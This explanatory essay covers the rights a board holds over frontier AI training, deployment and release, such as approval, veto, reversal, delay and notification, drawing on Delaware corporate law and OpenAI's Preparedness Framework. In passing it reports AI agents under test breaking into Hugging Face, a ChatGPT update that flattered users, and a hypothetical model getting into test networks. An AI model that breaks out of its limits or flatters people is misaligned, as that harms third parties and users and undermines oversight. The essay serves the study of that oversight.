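# Board decision rights over frontier model training, deployment and release

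## What can a board decide when a company trains and releases a frontier model?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models using software that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does well on enormous quantities of text and practice tasks. The company then decides who may use the model and under what safeguards. Executives and researchers make most of these choices, under the authority of the board of directors, the small group of people legally in charge of the company.

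OpenAI and Anthropic both say that their boards, or bodies linked to their boards, have a role in some decisions about training and release. Such a role is a decision right, meaning recognised authority to settle a question or to take a defined part in settling it. It may be a right to approve, veto, reverse or delay a decision, or only to be notified of it. How much the right matters depends heavily on which decision it covers, and a company makes other decisions about a model besides whether to release it.

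### The decisions in a model's life

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A company faces seven decisions within those stages, roughly in this order.

1. Starting a large training run. The run ties up a great deal of computing capacity, often for weeks or months. The company can abandon it and lose the money and the time. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Staff were doing smaller runs first, to check the safeguards.
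2. Continuing after a warning sign. A run carries on by default, so stopping it takes a decision and continuing may take none. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning that summer, for two weeks, on its latest models intended for deployment. Engineers can resume a paused run from a saved copy.
3. Internal deployment, which is use of the model by the developer's own staff and systems before or without public release. The company can cut off access whenever it likes, though it may not be able to repair what the model has already damaged or leaked. For its Astra model, OpenAI made an alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model behaves as its developers intend, a condition of wider internal use.
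4. Limited release to chosen customers. Anthropic restricted its Mythos 5 model to a group of partners in June 2026, as The Tech Outlook reported in *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).
5. General release. Anthropic opened a sister model, Fable 5, to all users in the same week. OpenAI went the other way with GPT-6.1 Astra in September and kept it back over safety concerns, a decision that CBS News covered in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).
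6. Publishing the weights. Anyone can then copy the model, run it on their own machines and, with some further training, strip out its safeguards.
7. Withdrawal. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for every customer at once, and can switch it on again later.

Publishing the weights is the only one of these decisions that a company cannot reverse, because nobody can recall the copies. Reversing the others does not undo their consequences. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and validate their doubts and anger. It began restoring the earlier version on 28 April, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Even this quick reversal did not help anyone who had already acted on the model's encouragement.

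Withdrawal is also reversible, and the company does not always choose it freely. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company on 12 June to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers to be sure of complying. Both were back by 1 July, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (2026).

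Serious harm can also occur before a model is released. OpenAI's August pause followed an incident in which agents being tested broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A board that can decide only on general release has no authority over testing that could lead to such an incident.

### What a board is, and how it hands work down

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets their boards' default powers. Under subsection (a) of the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a corporation's business "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors", unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation (its charter) provides otherwise. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*, a law-school text, describes this power as plenary and stresses that it belongs to the board, not the stockholders. The state's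 guide, Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, says directors generally have the duty as well as the power to make the company's business decisions.

Whether to train a model or sell access to it is a business decision like any other. A board can therefore vote to forbid a release, order a withdrawal, or replace a chief executive who will not comply, and it needs no special clause to do so.

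A board has to decide as a group. Under the default rules, a majority of the directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present carries a vote. On a board of nine, five directors can hold a valid meeting, and three of them can decide. Acting without a meeting is harder because every director must consent in writing.

The words "or under the direction of" let directors leave daily management to officers such as the chief executive, whose duties are set out in the bylaws or a board resolution. Large companies need this because directors usually meet only a few times a year and many have other jobs. The board can also delegate its authority to a committee of one or more directors. In a modern Delaware corporation, such a committee may exercise nearly all of the board's powers; the main exceptions are changing the bylaws and acting on matters that the statute reserves for a stockholder vote.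 A safety committee of two directors could therefore lawfully hold all of the board's power to stop a release, or it could have only a duty to read reports. Its powers depend much more on the resolution or bylaw that created it than on its name, and companies seldom publish these documents in full.

A board has to delegate some decisions. Under the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August, the safety, security and research teams receive an alert about any likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. No board could meet in that time, but directors can decide beforehand who has the power to pause and ask afterwards how those people used it.

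Directors also depend on the company's staff for information. Delaware law fully protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers, employees and committees, or from experts the company chose with reasonable care. This is sensible, since few directors could rerun a capability test themselves. But it means a board is generally within its rights to approve a model based on a summary by the people who want to release it.

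### Whose interests the directors serve

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names one or more public benefits it intends to promote. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance those benefits against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects.

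That is an instruction to weigh safety, though a weak one. Under the statute's safe harbour, a director's balancing decision meets the duty if it was informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. Members of the public cannot sue over the balance, and stockholders can do so only if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

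A Delaware court first ruled on the duties of public benefit corporation (PBC) directors on 29 July 2026. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the dispute concerned a financing that would raise two investors' stake in a company from about 25% of its stock to nearly 85%. In an ordinary corporation, directors who sell control must seek the best price for stockholders. The judge, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook, concluded in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026) that this duty does not bind PBC directors. He left open whether courts should examine such sales more strictly than other decisions, because the plaintiffs had not overcome the safe harbour.

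A dispute over a model release might turn out differently from one over convertible debt, but the safe harbour covers any decision that requires directors to balance competing interests. It seems to protect directors who vote to delay a model about as well as those who vote to release it. PBC status permits a board to put safety ahead of revenue but rarely forces it to.

A nonprofit parent is a charitable organisation with no owners that controls a for-profit company, usually through the power to choose the company's directors. The parent's board serves the charity's purpose rather than investors, but it can influence decisions about a model only through the company. OpenAI's nonprofit parent is the OpenAI Foundation.

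### Three sources of a board's power

A board's power to stop a model may come from general corporate law, from a safety framework, or from a charter or contract. These sources differ in how specific they are and in who could take the power away, but people often say that a board "can stop" a model without naming the source.

The board's general legal power is its widest, covering all seven decisions in a model's life, and executives cannot abolish it. Its weakness is that section 141(a) does not require a chief executive to bring a particular training run to the board or to wait for an answer. Directors with full power over a release may therefore learn of it from the news, too late to stop it.

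A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards, and on who decides. The evaluation organisation METR found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that these policies set conditions for halting development and deployment when safeguards fall short. A board's general power does not specify when to use it, but a framework can give the board an occasion to act by setting a threshold, requiring a report and naming who must receive it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, commits the company to testing models for dangerous capabilities during development and before deployment. A company can rewrite its own framework. There are legitimate reasons to do so, and METR expects revisions as developers learn more about the risks. A board that relies on a framework should at least know whether management can amend it without a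 board vote.

A right in a charter or contract is harder to remove. Changing a charter generally takes a stockholder vote as well as a board resolution, and changing a contract takes the consent of the other side, which might be an investor, a business partner or a state attorney general. The Delaware Code allows a charter to give one class of stock the right to elect certain directors, give some directors more votes than others, or move powers from the board to somebody else. A charter can therefore entrench a board's say over models or take it away.

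How long a claimed board right lasts depends partly on who would have to agree to remove it. If the executives it restrains can remove it on their own, it lasts only as long as they tolerate it.

### The four steps of a decision

A board with power over a decision can act at different stages of it. *Separation of Ownership and Control*, by the economists Fama and Jensen (1983), gives the standard account of these stages. It splits any decision in an organisation into four steps, which are initiation (making proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals to carry out), implementation (carrying them out) and monitoring (measuring how the people responsible performed and rewarding them accordingly).

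Fama and Jensen call initiating and implementing a decision "decision management", and ratifying and monitoring it "decision control". They argue that managers who spend other people's money do not bear most of the gains and losses, so they may serve themselves. An organisation limits the damage if the people who propose and execute a decision are not the only people who approve and judge it. Boards belong on the control side, where they ratify and monitor the important decisions, and hire, fire and pay the top managers. Much of the control also passes down the hierarchy, because the detailed knowledge that good decisions need is spread through the organisation and hard to transfer.

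Fama and Jensen's scheme fits AI developers well in one respect, since the people who built and tested a new model understand it best. It fits less well in two others. First, it was meant to explain how organisations protect investors, but much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on outsiders who hold no shares and elect no directors. A board could do everything the theory requires and still neglect them. Second, ratification requires a proposal. Nobody has to propose that a training run continue, so a troubling result in the middle of a run may never be put to anyone for a decision. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule would make continuing a run a decision that somebody could refuse to ratify,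 rather than the default.

Suppose a company has trained a model, which we'll call Heron, that turns out to be very good at finding flaws in software.

Staff well below the board initiate the decision. The product team proposes a general release in three weeks. The safety team, which has watched Heron break into a test network, proposes first giving a few dozen security firms access for six weeks. Before any senior person reads either memo, researchers have chosen which tests to run, how hard to push the model and what counts as a pass.

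At ratification, the chief executive chooses the limited release but shortens it to three weeks. If the company's framework requires a board committee's approval, the company must wait for the committee's vote before releasing Heron. If the committee only has a right to notice, it receives a summary, and the chief executive's approval is enough for the release. If no document mentions the board, the directors can still meet and vote against the release if they learn about Heron in time.

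Engineers are responsible for implementation. They open the accounts, set the filters that block dangerous requests, and make small but important choices, such as which applicants count as security firms.

The company begins monitoring Heron at once. In the second week, a customer finds a phrasing that gets around the filters. On-call staff restrict access that evening, and the directors hear about it the next morning. They can accept the fix, bring in an outside evaluator, order a full withdrawal or replace the chief executive. If the company had published Heron's weights instead, the directors could still replace the chief executive but could not withdraw the model.

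## How do approval, veto, reversal, delay and notification rights differ?

Whether Heron's release waited for the directors or went ahead without them could have depended on a few words in a policy. Company lawyers often draft such wording. Many British companies keep a schedule of "matters reserved for the board", which the Chartered Governance Institute's *Matters reserved for the board* describes as decisions that only the board as a whole should take, while executives run the business from day to day. A joint venture, a company owned by two or more firms, usually has a similar list. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Who owns the joint venture company?*, the venture may do the things on that list only with the approval of an agreed percentage of its shareholders or directors.

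Both lists consist of approval rights. A board may instead hold a right of veto, reversal, delay or notification over a model. These rights differ in who must act first, what happens if the board stays silent, whether the board acts before or after the event, what information triggers the right, and who can take it away. In the table, "board" means whichever body holds the right, including a committee or an outside panel.

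| Right | Who must act first | If the board stays silent | Before or after the event | What triggers it | Who can take it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Management, by asking | Nothing proceeds | Before | A request for a vote | Whoever can delete management's duty to wait |
| Veto | Management, by giving notice; the board must then object | The action proceeds | Before | Notice of a planned action | Whoever can shorten or delete the notice period |
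| Reversal | The board, by overruling | The decision stands | After the decision, and usually after the event | News of the decision or its effects | For a full board, a charter amendment or stockholder agreement; for a committee, the board |
| Delay | The board, by postponing | The action proceeds on schedule | Before, or partway through | Notice of a plan, or an unmet condition | Whoever can change the length or the condition |
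| Notification | Management, by reporting | The action proceeds | Either | An event that meets the reporting threshold | Whoever sets the threshold |

Under an approval right, the people who want to proceed must first get the board's consent. If the directors are travelling, cannot agree or do not read the report, the model cannot move to the next stage. The UK Parliament controls some secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act, in the same way. *Parliamentary control and scrutiny*, part of Erskine May, the standard guide to parliamentary practice, explains that under the affirmative procedure a rule has no effect, or no continuing effect, unless Parliament has expressly approved it. Executives who control a company's policy may be able to remove the approval requirement, but ignoring it unnoticed would be harder because releasing a model without a vote would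 clearly breach the policy.

A veto right shifts the burden to the board, because the action goes ahead unless the board says no in time. Its value therefore depends on how much notice the board gets. Management can weaken a veto by sending the papers later, even if the wording of the right stays the same.

Lawyers sometimes treat approval and veto as the same thing. Ken Moelis, the founder of an investment bank, had a contract that required the bank's board to get his written consent before taking any of eighteen kinds of action. When a stockholder sued, the company argued that Moelis held only vetoes. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) replied that rewriting the clauses as vetoes would change nothing, since Moelis could block the board either way.

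That seems right for Moelis, who was also the bank's chief executive and chairman and so was very unlikely to miss a proposal. It is much less true of part-time directors who meet every couple of months. If they miss the deadline, the launch goes ahead under a veto right but not under an approval right.

Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the ruling in January 2026 because the plaintiff had sued too late, and did not decide whether the contract broke the rule that directors manage the company. The legislature had meanwhile passed section 122(18) of the state's corporation law, which broadly authorises agreements of this kind (Laster, 2026, *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*). A Delaware company can now sign a contract that lets a stockholder block its board's decisions.

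A reversal right lets its holder undo or replace a decision that someone else has already made. The decision stands unless the board acts. Most UK secondary legislation works this way. According to the UK Parliament's *Negative procedure*, such a rule becomes law without a vote, and either House can annul it within a set period, usually 40 days. The House of Commons last annulled one in 1979.

Under Delaware law, a full board can order a withdrawal even without a reversal clause in the safety framework, so deleting the clause would do little to reduce the board's power. Removing that power would require a change to the charter or an agreement with a stockholder. A committee can lose its right of reversal more easily, because the board can usually take back what it has delegated.

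A delay right postpones an action for a set time or until someone meets a condition. When a fixed delay ends, management may proceed even if nobody has dealt with the problem that prompted it. A conditional delay can be much stronger, depending on who judges whether the company has met the condition. A right to delay "until the board is satisfied" is in effect an approval right. If the chief executive is the judge, the board's right is closer to a request, because the chief executive can end the delay.

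A notification right entitles the board only to be told. Neither its silence nor its objection has any formal effect. Management can undermine this right without amending it by deciding that an event falls below the reporting threshold. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) includes the choice of which incidents to class as minor among the earlier decisions that can make a release inevitable. Staff usually make that choice long before any director sees a report.

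The rules can specify what happens if the board does not respond, and there are options between stopping everything and letting everything proceed. Some UK rules take effect as soon as a minister makes them but lapse unless Parliament approves them within a fixed period, as Erskine May's *Time limits* explains. An AI company could similarly launch a model on condition that access ends after 14 days unless a committee has voted to continue it. Some joint ventures instead fall back on the previous arrangement. Ankura's *Who's in Charge?* (2020) examined 30 agreements for ventures with two equal owners and found that 30% carried over the previous year's budget if the owners could not agree on a new one. The equivalent for a model launch is to keep serving the old model, which is usually tolerable. A training run has no such comfortable fallback, because keeping things as they are may mean letting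 the run continue.

### A release on day 0

The numbers in this example are invented. Heron is due for general release on day 0. On day −3, a board committee receives a safety report showing that Heron can break into ordinary company networks. The committee next meets on day 7, and its members would vote against the release if they had the chance. Nobody else intervenes. If the committee has a delay right, it can postpone the release once, by 14 days.

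The company might keep Heron on its own servers and let customers send it requests through an application programming interface (API), or it might publish the weights. The table shows the number of days on which the public can use Heron during the 30 days starting on day 0.

| Right | API; committee waits for day 7 | Published weights; committee waits for day 7 | API or weights; committee votes by phone on day −1 |
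|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Veto | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Reversal | 7 | 30 | 0 |
| Delay of 14 days | 30 | 30 | 16 |
| Notification | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Under the approval right, the company has to hold Heron until day 7, when the committee says no. The drawback is that the company would have had to wait the week even if Heron had been safe.

The veto fails because it expires on day 0, a week before the committee meets. A rule requiring at least ten days' notice would have delayed the launch to day 7 and given the committee its vote, because the meeting is ten days after the report. With three days' notice, directors can use a veto only if they are willing to meet within those three days.

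With a reversal right, the committee orders Heron's withdrawal on day 7, after seven days of public use. A delay right is useless if the committee waits until after the launch. If the committee uses it by phone on day −1, the launch moves to day 14, leaving 16 days of exposure in the window. During the two-week delay, the safety team may fix the problem or persuade the chief executive to hold the model back, but the committee cannot make either happen.

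If the company publishes the weights, the only number that changes is the exposure under a reversal right, which rises from 7 days to 30. The committee can still order staff to take down the download page on day 7, but by then anyone who wanted a copy has had a week to get one. The exposure continues past day 30, where the count ends. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over an irreversible decision is meaningful only if somebody can prevent or constrain the decision before it becomes irreversible. For published weights, this leaves approval, a veto with enough notice, or a long enough delay.

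A seven-day wait for a meeting is optimistic. Mitie's *Schedule of matters reserved for the Board* (2025), from a British facilities company, says that its board normally meets six times a year. If those meetings are evenly spaced, they are about 61 days apart, and a report that arrives on a random day waits about 30 days on average. The same schedule lets the chair call extra meetings and sets the quorum at two directors, who may attend by telephone. Such a board could hold an emergency vote within hours if someone reads the report and thinks it warrants one. In the example, whether someone calls an emergency meeting matters more than whether the committee holds a veto or a reversal right.

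### The same dates in a training run

Now suppose Heron is unfinished. On day 0 it is due to start a new stage of training, in which it will practise breaking into test networks. The company has reserved a computer cluster that costs $2 million a day (an invented figure), even when idle. The committee again receives a worrying report on day −3 and meets on day 7.

Public exposure no longer distinguishes the rights, because it is zero under all of them. The danger begins inside the company on day 0, where Heron may escape the test network or damage the systems around it. Under an approval right, the cluster sits idle for seven days, at a cost of $14 million. If the committee misses its chance to veto, or has only a right to be notified, training runs for all 30 days with no idle time. Under a reversal right, training runs for seven days before the committee stops it. The company may then have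 to discard $14 million worth of work, although engineers can return to the copy they saved on day 0. If the committee uses its delay right by phone on day −1, the cluster sits idle for 14 days, at a cost of $28 million, and training then starts anyway.

The company can reduce the idle cost by giving the computers other work. Still, under an approval right it pays the $14 million even if the report turns out to be a false alarm. The finance department can see that loss at once, while nobody can observe an accident that was prevented. Executives are therefore likely to resist approval rights over training more than over a release they could postpone by a week at modest cost.

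A right of reversal is more useful during training than after weights are published, because deleting a week's training restores the earlier model. Reversal cannot undo anything the model did outside the cluster during that week.

Internal deployment adds to the problem because staff may have used a less restricted version of a model for weeks before its public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 primer, predicts that the companies building the most advanced systems will be the first to deploy them, for their own use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that companies often use in-house "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and that internal systems may be able to edit experimental code or launch training runs.

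Reversal and notification rights also depend on someone recognising the event that should trigger them. In May 2026, OpenAI engineers saw unauthorised network traffic from agents that were later involved in the Hugging Face break-in, but they did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat this gap of about two months as something companies should measure. During those months, a board with a reversal right could have stopped the work but would have had no obvious reason to do so. A right to be told of "serious incidents" would have depended on someone recognising that this was one.

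An approval right can avoid part of this difficulty if it requires the company to ask for permission at a fixed point in the run, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly ask laboratories to publish in advance which checks they must complete before the next consequential step. Such a rule would give someone a scheduled occasion to ask what the traffic meant, though it would not provide the answer.

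### How the rights combine

The last column of the release table shows a reversal right combined with advance notice. Management has decided to release Heron but has not yet done so, so the committee can overturn the decision and prevent the release. Without advance notice, the committee could use the same right only after Heron was released.

The combination is still a little weaker than a true veto. By the day before launch, the chief executive has made the decision and perhaps told customers, so the directors have to overrule a colleague publicly. They can act before launch if they have a right to reverse "decisions", but not if they can only withdraw "released models".

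Timely notice may be all a board of directors needs, because it can then use its general legal power to block a decision. An advisory panel can receive the same notice and have no power to stop the decision. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) makes this point about ethics boards, which usually cannot force the directors to act. A promise that "the board will be informed before release" is therefore fairly strong when "the board" means the board of directors, but weak when it means almost any other body.

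Adding a clause can also weaken a right. The founders of Goosehead, an American insurance business, had a contract requiring their approval for actions including large mergers, large share issues and changes to the size of the board. In June 2026 Laster approved a settlement that lets Goosehead's board act without their approval if it reasonably determines that its legal duties require it. The board must normally give the founders reasonable notice and a chance to speak at a meeting first. In those cases, the founders have only a right to be told, to be heard and perhaps to sue. An exception for "urgent" launches could weaken a safety committee's approval right in the same way, especially if the person who decides what is urgent also wants to launch.

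Directors can slow a launch by asking questions, without invoking any right to delay it. Suppose the committee has an approval right over Heron and, on day 7, asks for another test that takes two weeks. The results arrive on day 21, but if the committee meets only every 61 days and nobody calls an extra meeting, it votes on day 68. A reasonable request has then delayed the decision by two months without any refusal appearing in the minutes.

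The same question has less force under a veto or notification right, because the launch can go ahead before anyone answers it. A prudent chief executive may still wait, because the board sets their pay and launching without answering it is risky. It would also look very bad if the question proved to be a good one.

Boards seem to request information more often than they object. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, in *What Do Boards Really Do?*, studied the minutes of board and committee meetings at eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. The boards disagreed with the chief executive on 2.5% of the issues they discussed and asked for further information or an update on 8%. Many of those requests probably delayed nothing, and state-linked Israeli companies differ greatly from AI laboratories. But counting only formal refusals will miss some of a board's influence over timing.

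### Should a board approve launches at all?

One argument for weaker rights is speed, since a company may change its models often and some changes make them safer. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced a flattering version of ChatGPT with an earlier one. If every such change had needed a board vote, the flattering version would have stayed in service until the directors could meet. Any sensible approval right therefore needs an exemption for withdrawals and urgent fixes, and someone has to decide what counts as a fix.

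Approval can also blur responsibility. If a model causes harm after the board approved its release, the chief executive can point to the vote and the directors can point to the summary they were given, whereas a chief executive who released it alone would clearly own the decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every consequential decision to have an identifiable owner, who should be a person rather than a committee. Laster quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow making a similar point, that if B reviews every decision A makes, authority has moved from A to B. In an AI company, authority would move to directors, who understand the model less well and think about it less often.

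The board also judges the chief executive. Directors who voted for a disastrous launch must decide whether to dismiss the executive for a choice they endorsed, and they may be lenient to avoid blaming themselves.

These are good reasons to keep boards out of routine launches, but weaker reasons to deny them approval rights altogether. In Fama and Jensen's terms, refusing a release is control rather than management, since a director can do it without choosing the training data or designing the filters. Similarly, under German law the supervisory board may not manage the business, but certain kinds of transaction need its consent. If the board refuses, the executives can ask the shareholders to overrule it, which takes three quarters of the votes cast.

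The worry about whether a board can judge management neutrally also applies to weaker rights. A board that knew about a dangerous launch in advance, had the legal power to stop it and said nothing is hardly neutral afterwards. Directors who approved a launch can still ask whether the chief executive told them the truth and built the promised safeguards. The power to dismiss the chief executive is not an adequate substitute for the power to refuse a launch. It lets the board punish a bad release, or threaten to, but the release may already have happened.

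Approval may become a formality. In the minutes that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied, management gave the board only one option on 99% of the issues. A committee that receives a single recommendation from managers who have already scheduled the launch will probably approve it. Fama and Jensen expected an effective board to seek information from lower-level managers as well as from top executives. Without an independent source like this, an approval right may add very little scrutiny.

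A right can change what people propose even if its holder never exercises it. Laster observed that directors who expected Moelis to refuse something might never suggest it. A product team that knows a committee must vote on Heron may run an awkward test before anyone asks for it, or drop the riskiest feature. It is hard to establish how much this happens, because abandoned proposals leave little trace.

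The balance between protection and speed depends mostly on whether the company can reverse the decision. For an ordinary update to a model behind an API, early notice and the power to reverse the update quickly give the board most of the protection of an approval right with much less delay. Published weights can't be recalled, so the board can refuse only before release, and avoiding a week's delay looks like a weak reason to give up that chance. A risky training run falls between the two. The company can return to a saved copy of the model, but leaving computers idle is expensive, and if the model escapes, the company might never regain control of it.

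*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve companies and found that a board-level risk committee provided oversight at only three. In most cases, the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to go ahead.

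## What can OpenAI's board do under the Preparedness Framework?

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive decides whether to release a model, and the board can overrule that decision. The company does not need the board's approval to launch a model, and the framework does not require executives to tell directors beforehand. These arrangements are in Appendix B of version 2, which OpenAI published on 15 April 2025.

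### From test results to a launch

The framework covers only risks of severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model has a High capability if it would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical capability if it would create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. The framework almost certainly did not cover the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users, so directors who wanted to stop it would have had to rely on company law.

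The procedure applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, to agents for internal use that substantially advance the frontier, and to big changes in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights. If it is unclear whether a model counts, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of leaders from across the company, decides. For a model that does count, OpenAI set out these steps:

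1. Staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the SAG. The SAG can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that it needs deeper testing, for example by outside experts.
2. If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report sets out the ways severe harm could happen, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk remains.
3. The SAG recommends deploying the model, testing the safeguards further, or changing the safeguards or the terms of release. It tries to keep any further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".
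4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks" and giving the go or no-go on deployment.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) "can review decisions" and require reports from the executives. The board "may reverse a decision" if it finds that necessary, and may also order "a revised course of action".

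The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can only advise. Appendix B says it "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so the chief executive can decide without it, and a launch can go ahead while the SAG is still asking for another test. The chief executive or a delegate also appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a nonprofit's assessment of AI companies, recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the SAG. That would in effect give the SAG an approval right over launches. The chief executive would still appoint the SAG's members and could decline to reappoint them a year later. But if the SAG refused to approve a launch, the directors would probably hear of it.

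The board's power over a launch is the right to reverse a decision, and Appendix B sets no deadline for using it. Suppose the SAG sends its recommendation on Heron to the chief executive on day −3, the chief executive approves the launch the next day, and Heron goes on sale on day 0. Appendix B does not require anyone to tell the SSC during those three days. If the directors hear before the launch, they can block it or require a "revised course of action", which could be two more weeks of tests or a release to a few dozen customers, but after the launch they can only withdraw a model that people are already using.

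It is also slightly unclear which directors hold this right. Appendix B lets the SSC review decisions but reserves the power to reverse them for "the Board", meaning the "OpenAI Board of Directors". Since the restructuring of October 2025, that could be the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation or the board of OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company. It is probably the Foundation's board, because the SSC is now a committee of that board and, according to the OpenAI Foundation, governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. The answer matters less than it might because the restructuring agreements let the SSC require measures up to halting a release, as Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that follows the restructuring, points out.

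### What the board used to receive

The first version of the framework, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), is dated 18 December 2023. Its sentences on the board's power to reverse a decision and on filibustering are almost identical to those in version 2. The large difference is in how the directors would learn about decisions they could reverse.

Under the beta, the SAG's chair forwarded each case to the executives and shared it with the board, so directors were supposed to have the evidence and the SAG's draft recommendation before the decision, at the same time as the chief executive. OpenAI (2023) also undertook to send the board appropriate documentation without being asked. The Preparedness team, which ran the dangerous-capability tests, was to write a monthly report for the SAG, the executives and the board. The board could ask for independent outsiders to audit the test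 results, and the executives were to consult the board when appointing SAG members.

Version 2 contains none of these five provisions. It gives the SSC "visibility into processes", which is vaguer than a copy of each case, and the SSC has to ask for anything else. Any employee may also ask for a summary of a model's test results and the SAG's recommendation, subject to limits for sensitive information. Directors can demand much more than a summary, but like employees, they have to know that there is something worth asking about.

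Under the beta version, the directors would have received the Heron file on day −3. Three days is short notice, but long enough for a vote by phone. Version 2 does not guarantee them any notice.

The beta version of the framework required executives to send directors the safety file on each new model. Losing that requirement is more serious than it looks, because Delaware law does not impose it. The framework still lets the board reverse decisions, but that clause largely restates the power directors already have under Delaware law to overrule a chief executive.

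OpenAI gave little explanation for these changes. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, promised "clearer operational guidance" on matters including governance. The change log lists twelve key changes, and its governance entry describes the SAG's advice to the executives without mentioning the board. Elsewhere in version 2, OpenAI said it could now develop and deploy better models more often. That is a fair reason not to send part-time directors a file on every model, but a poor reason to drop a monthly report, whose length need not depend on the number of launches, or the right to request an audit, which requires no work until someone uses it.

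Restoring the monthly report would now take more than putting the requirement back in writing. OpenAI has since broken up the team that was meant to write the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The article also gave an argument for spreading the work around: warnings sent to a central team can end up filed and not acted on. Even so, someone would have to collect the findings before they reached the board.

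Both versions allow a fast track for emergencies, in which the SAG handles a report urgently and its chair coordinates an immediate response with the executives. Neither version requires them to tell the board while this is happening.

Executives may tell the directors far more than the framework requires. A statement made between the framework's two versions suggests that they sometimes have.

### The power to delay a release

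OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. That September, after the committee had spent 90 days reviewing the company's safety processes, OpenAI announced that it would become an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), executives would brief the SSC on the safety evaluations for major model releases. The committee would also oversee launches "along with the full board", with "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed".

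This is a right to delay a release until concerns are addressed, but OpenAI did not specify who decides when they have been. It also did not say whether the committee, which had four members at the time, can act alone or needs the rest of the board. Either way, the release goes ahead if the directors read the briefing and do nothing.

The briefing makes this right to delay a release considerably more useful, because the committee hears about a model's evaluations while it can still act before the release. However, OpenAI promised the briefing only for "major model releases" and did not specify a minimum number of days between the briefing and the launch. OpenAI also promised the SSC and the board regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models, and on monitoring after release.

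OpenAI (2025) restated the committee's authority to delay in February 2025, in an update on its voluntary commitments for the AI summit in Paris. Version 2 of the framework, published two months later, does not mention delay or briefings. The omission probably did not abolish the power, since an order to wait is one kind of "revised course of action". According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter has also since testified in court that the SSC has delayed releases. But the only basis for the power in the framework is now the general clause, which gives the right to act to the board, not the committee.

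The table compares the rights that OpenAI set out in the three documents. A dash means that the document has no such provision.

| Right of the board or SSC | December 2023 beta | September 2024 statement | April 2025 version | Kind of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To see a case before the decision | Every case, along with the executives | Briefings on major releases | – | Notification |
| To get regular reports | Monthly | "Regular", with no interval given | – | Notification |
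| To get information on request | Yes, including outside audits | – | Yes, with no mention of audits | Notification, if the directors ask |
| To postpone a release | – | Until safety concerns are addressed | – | Delay |
| To overrule the executives | Yes | – | Yes | Reversal |
| To approve launch criteria | – | SSC approves a new safety framework | – | Approval, but of rules and not of models |

None of the rights in the table is a right to approve a particular model or a veto with a notice period. The September 2024 right to delay a release comes closest to a veto, provided the committee itself decides when its concerns have been met.

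### Training and the rule to halt

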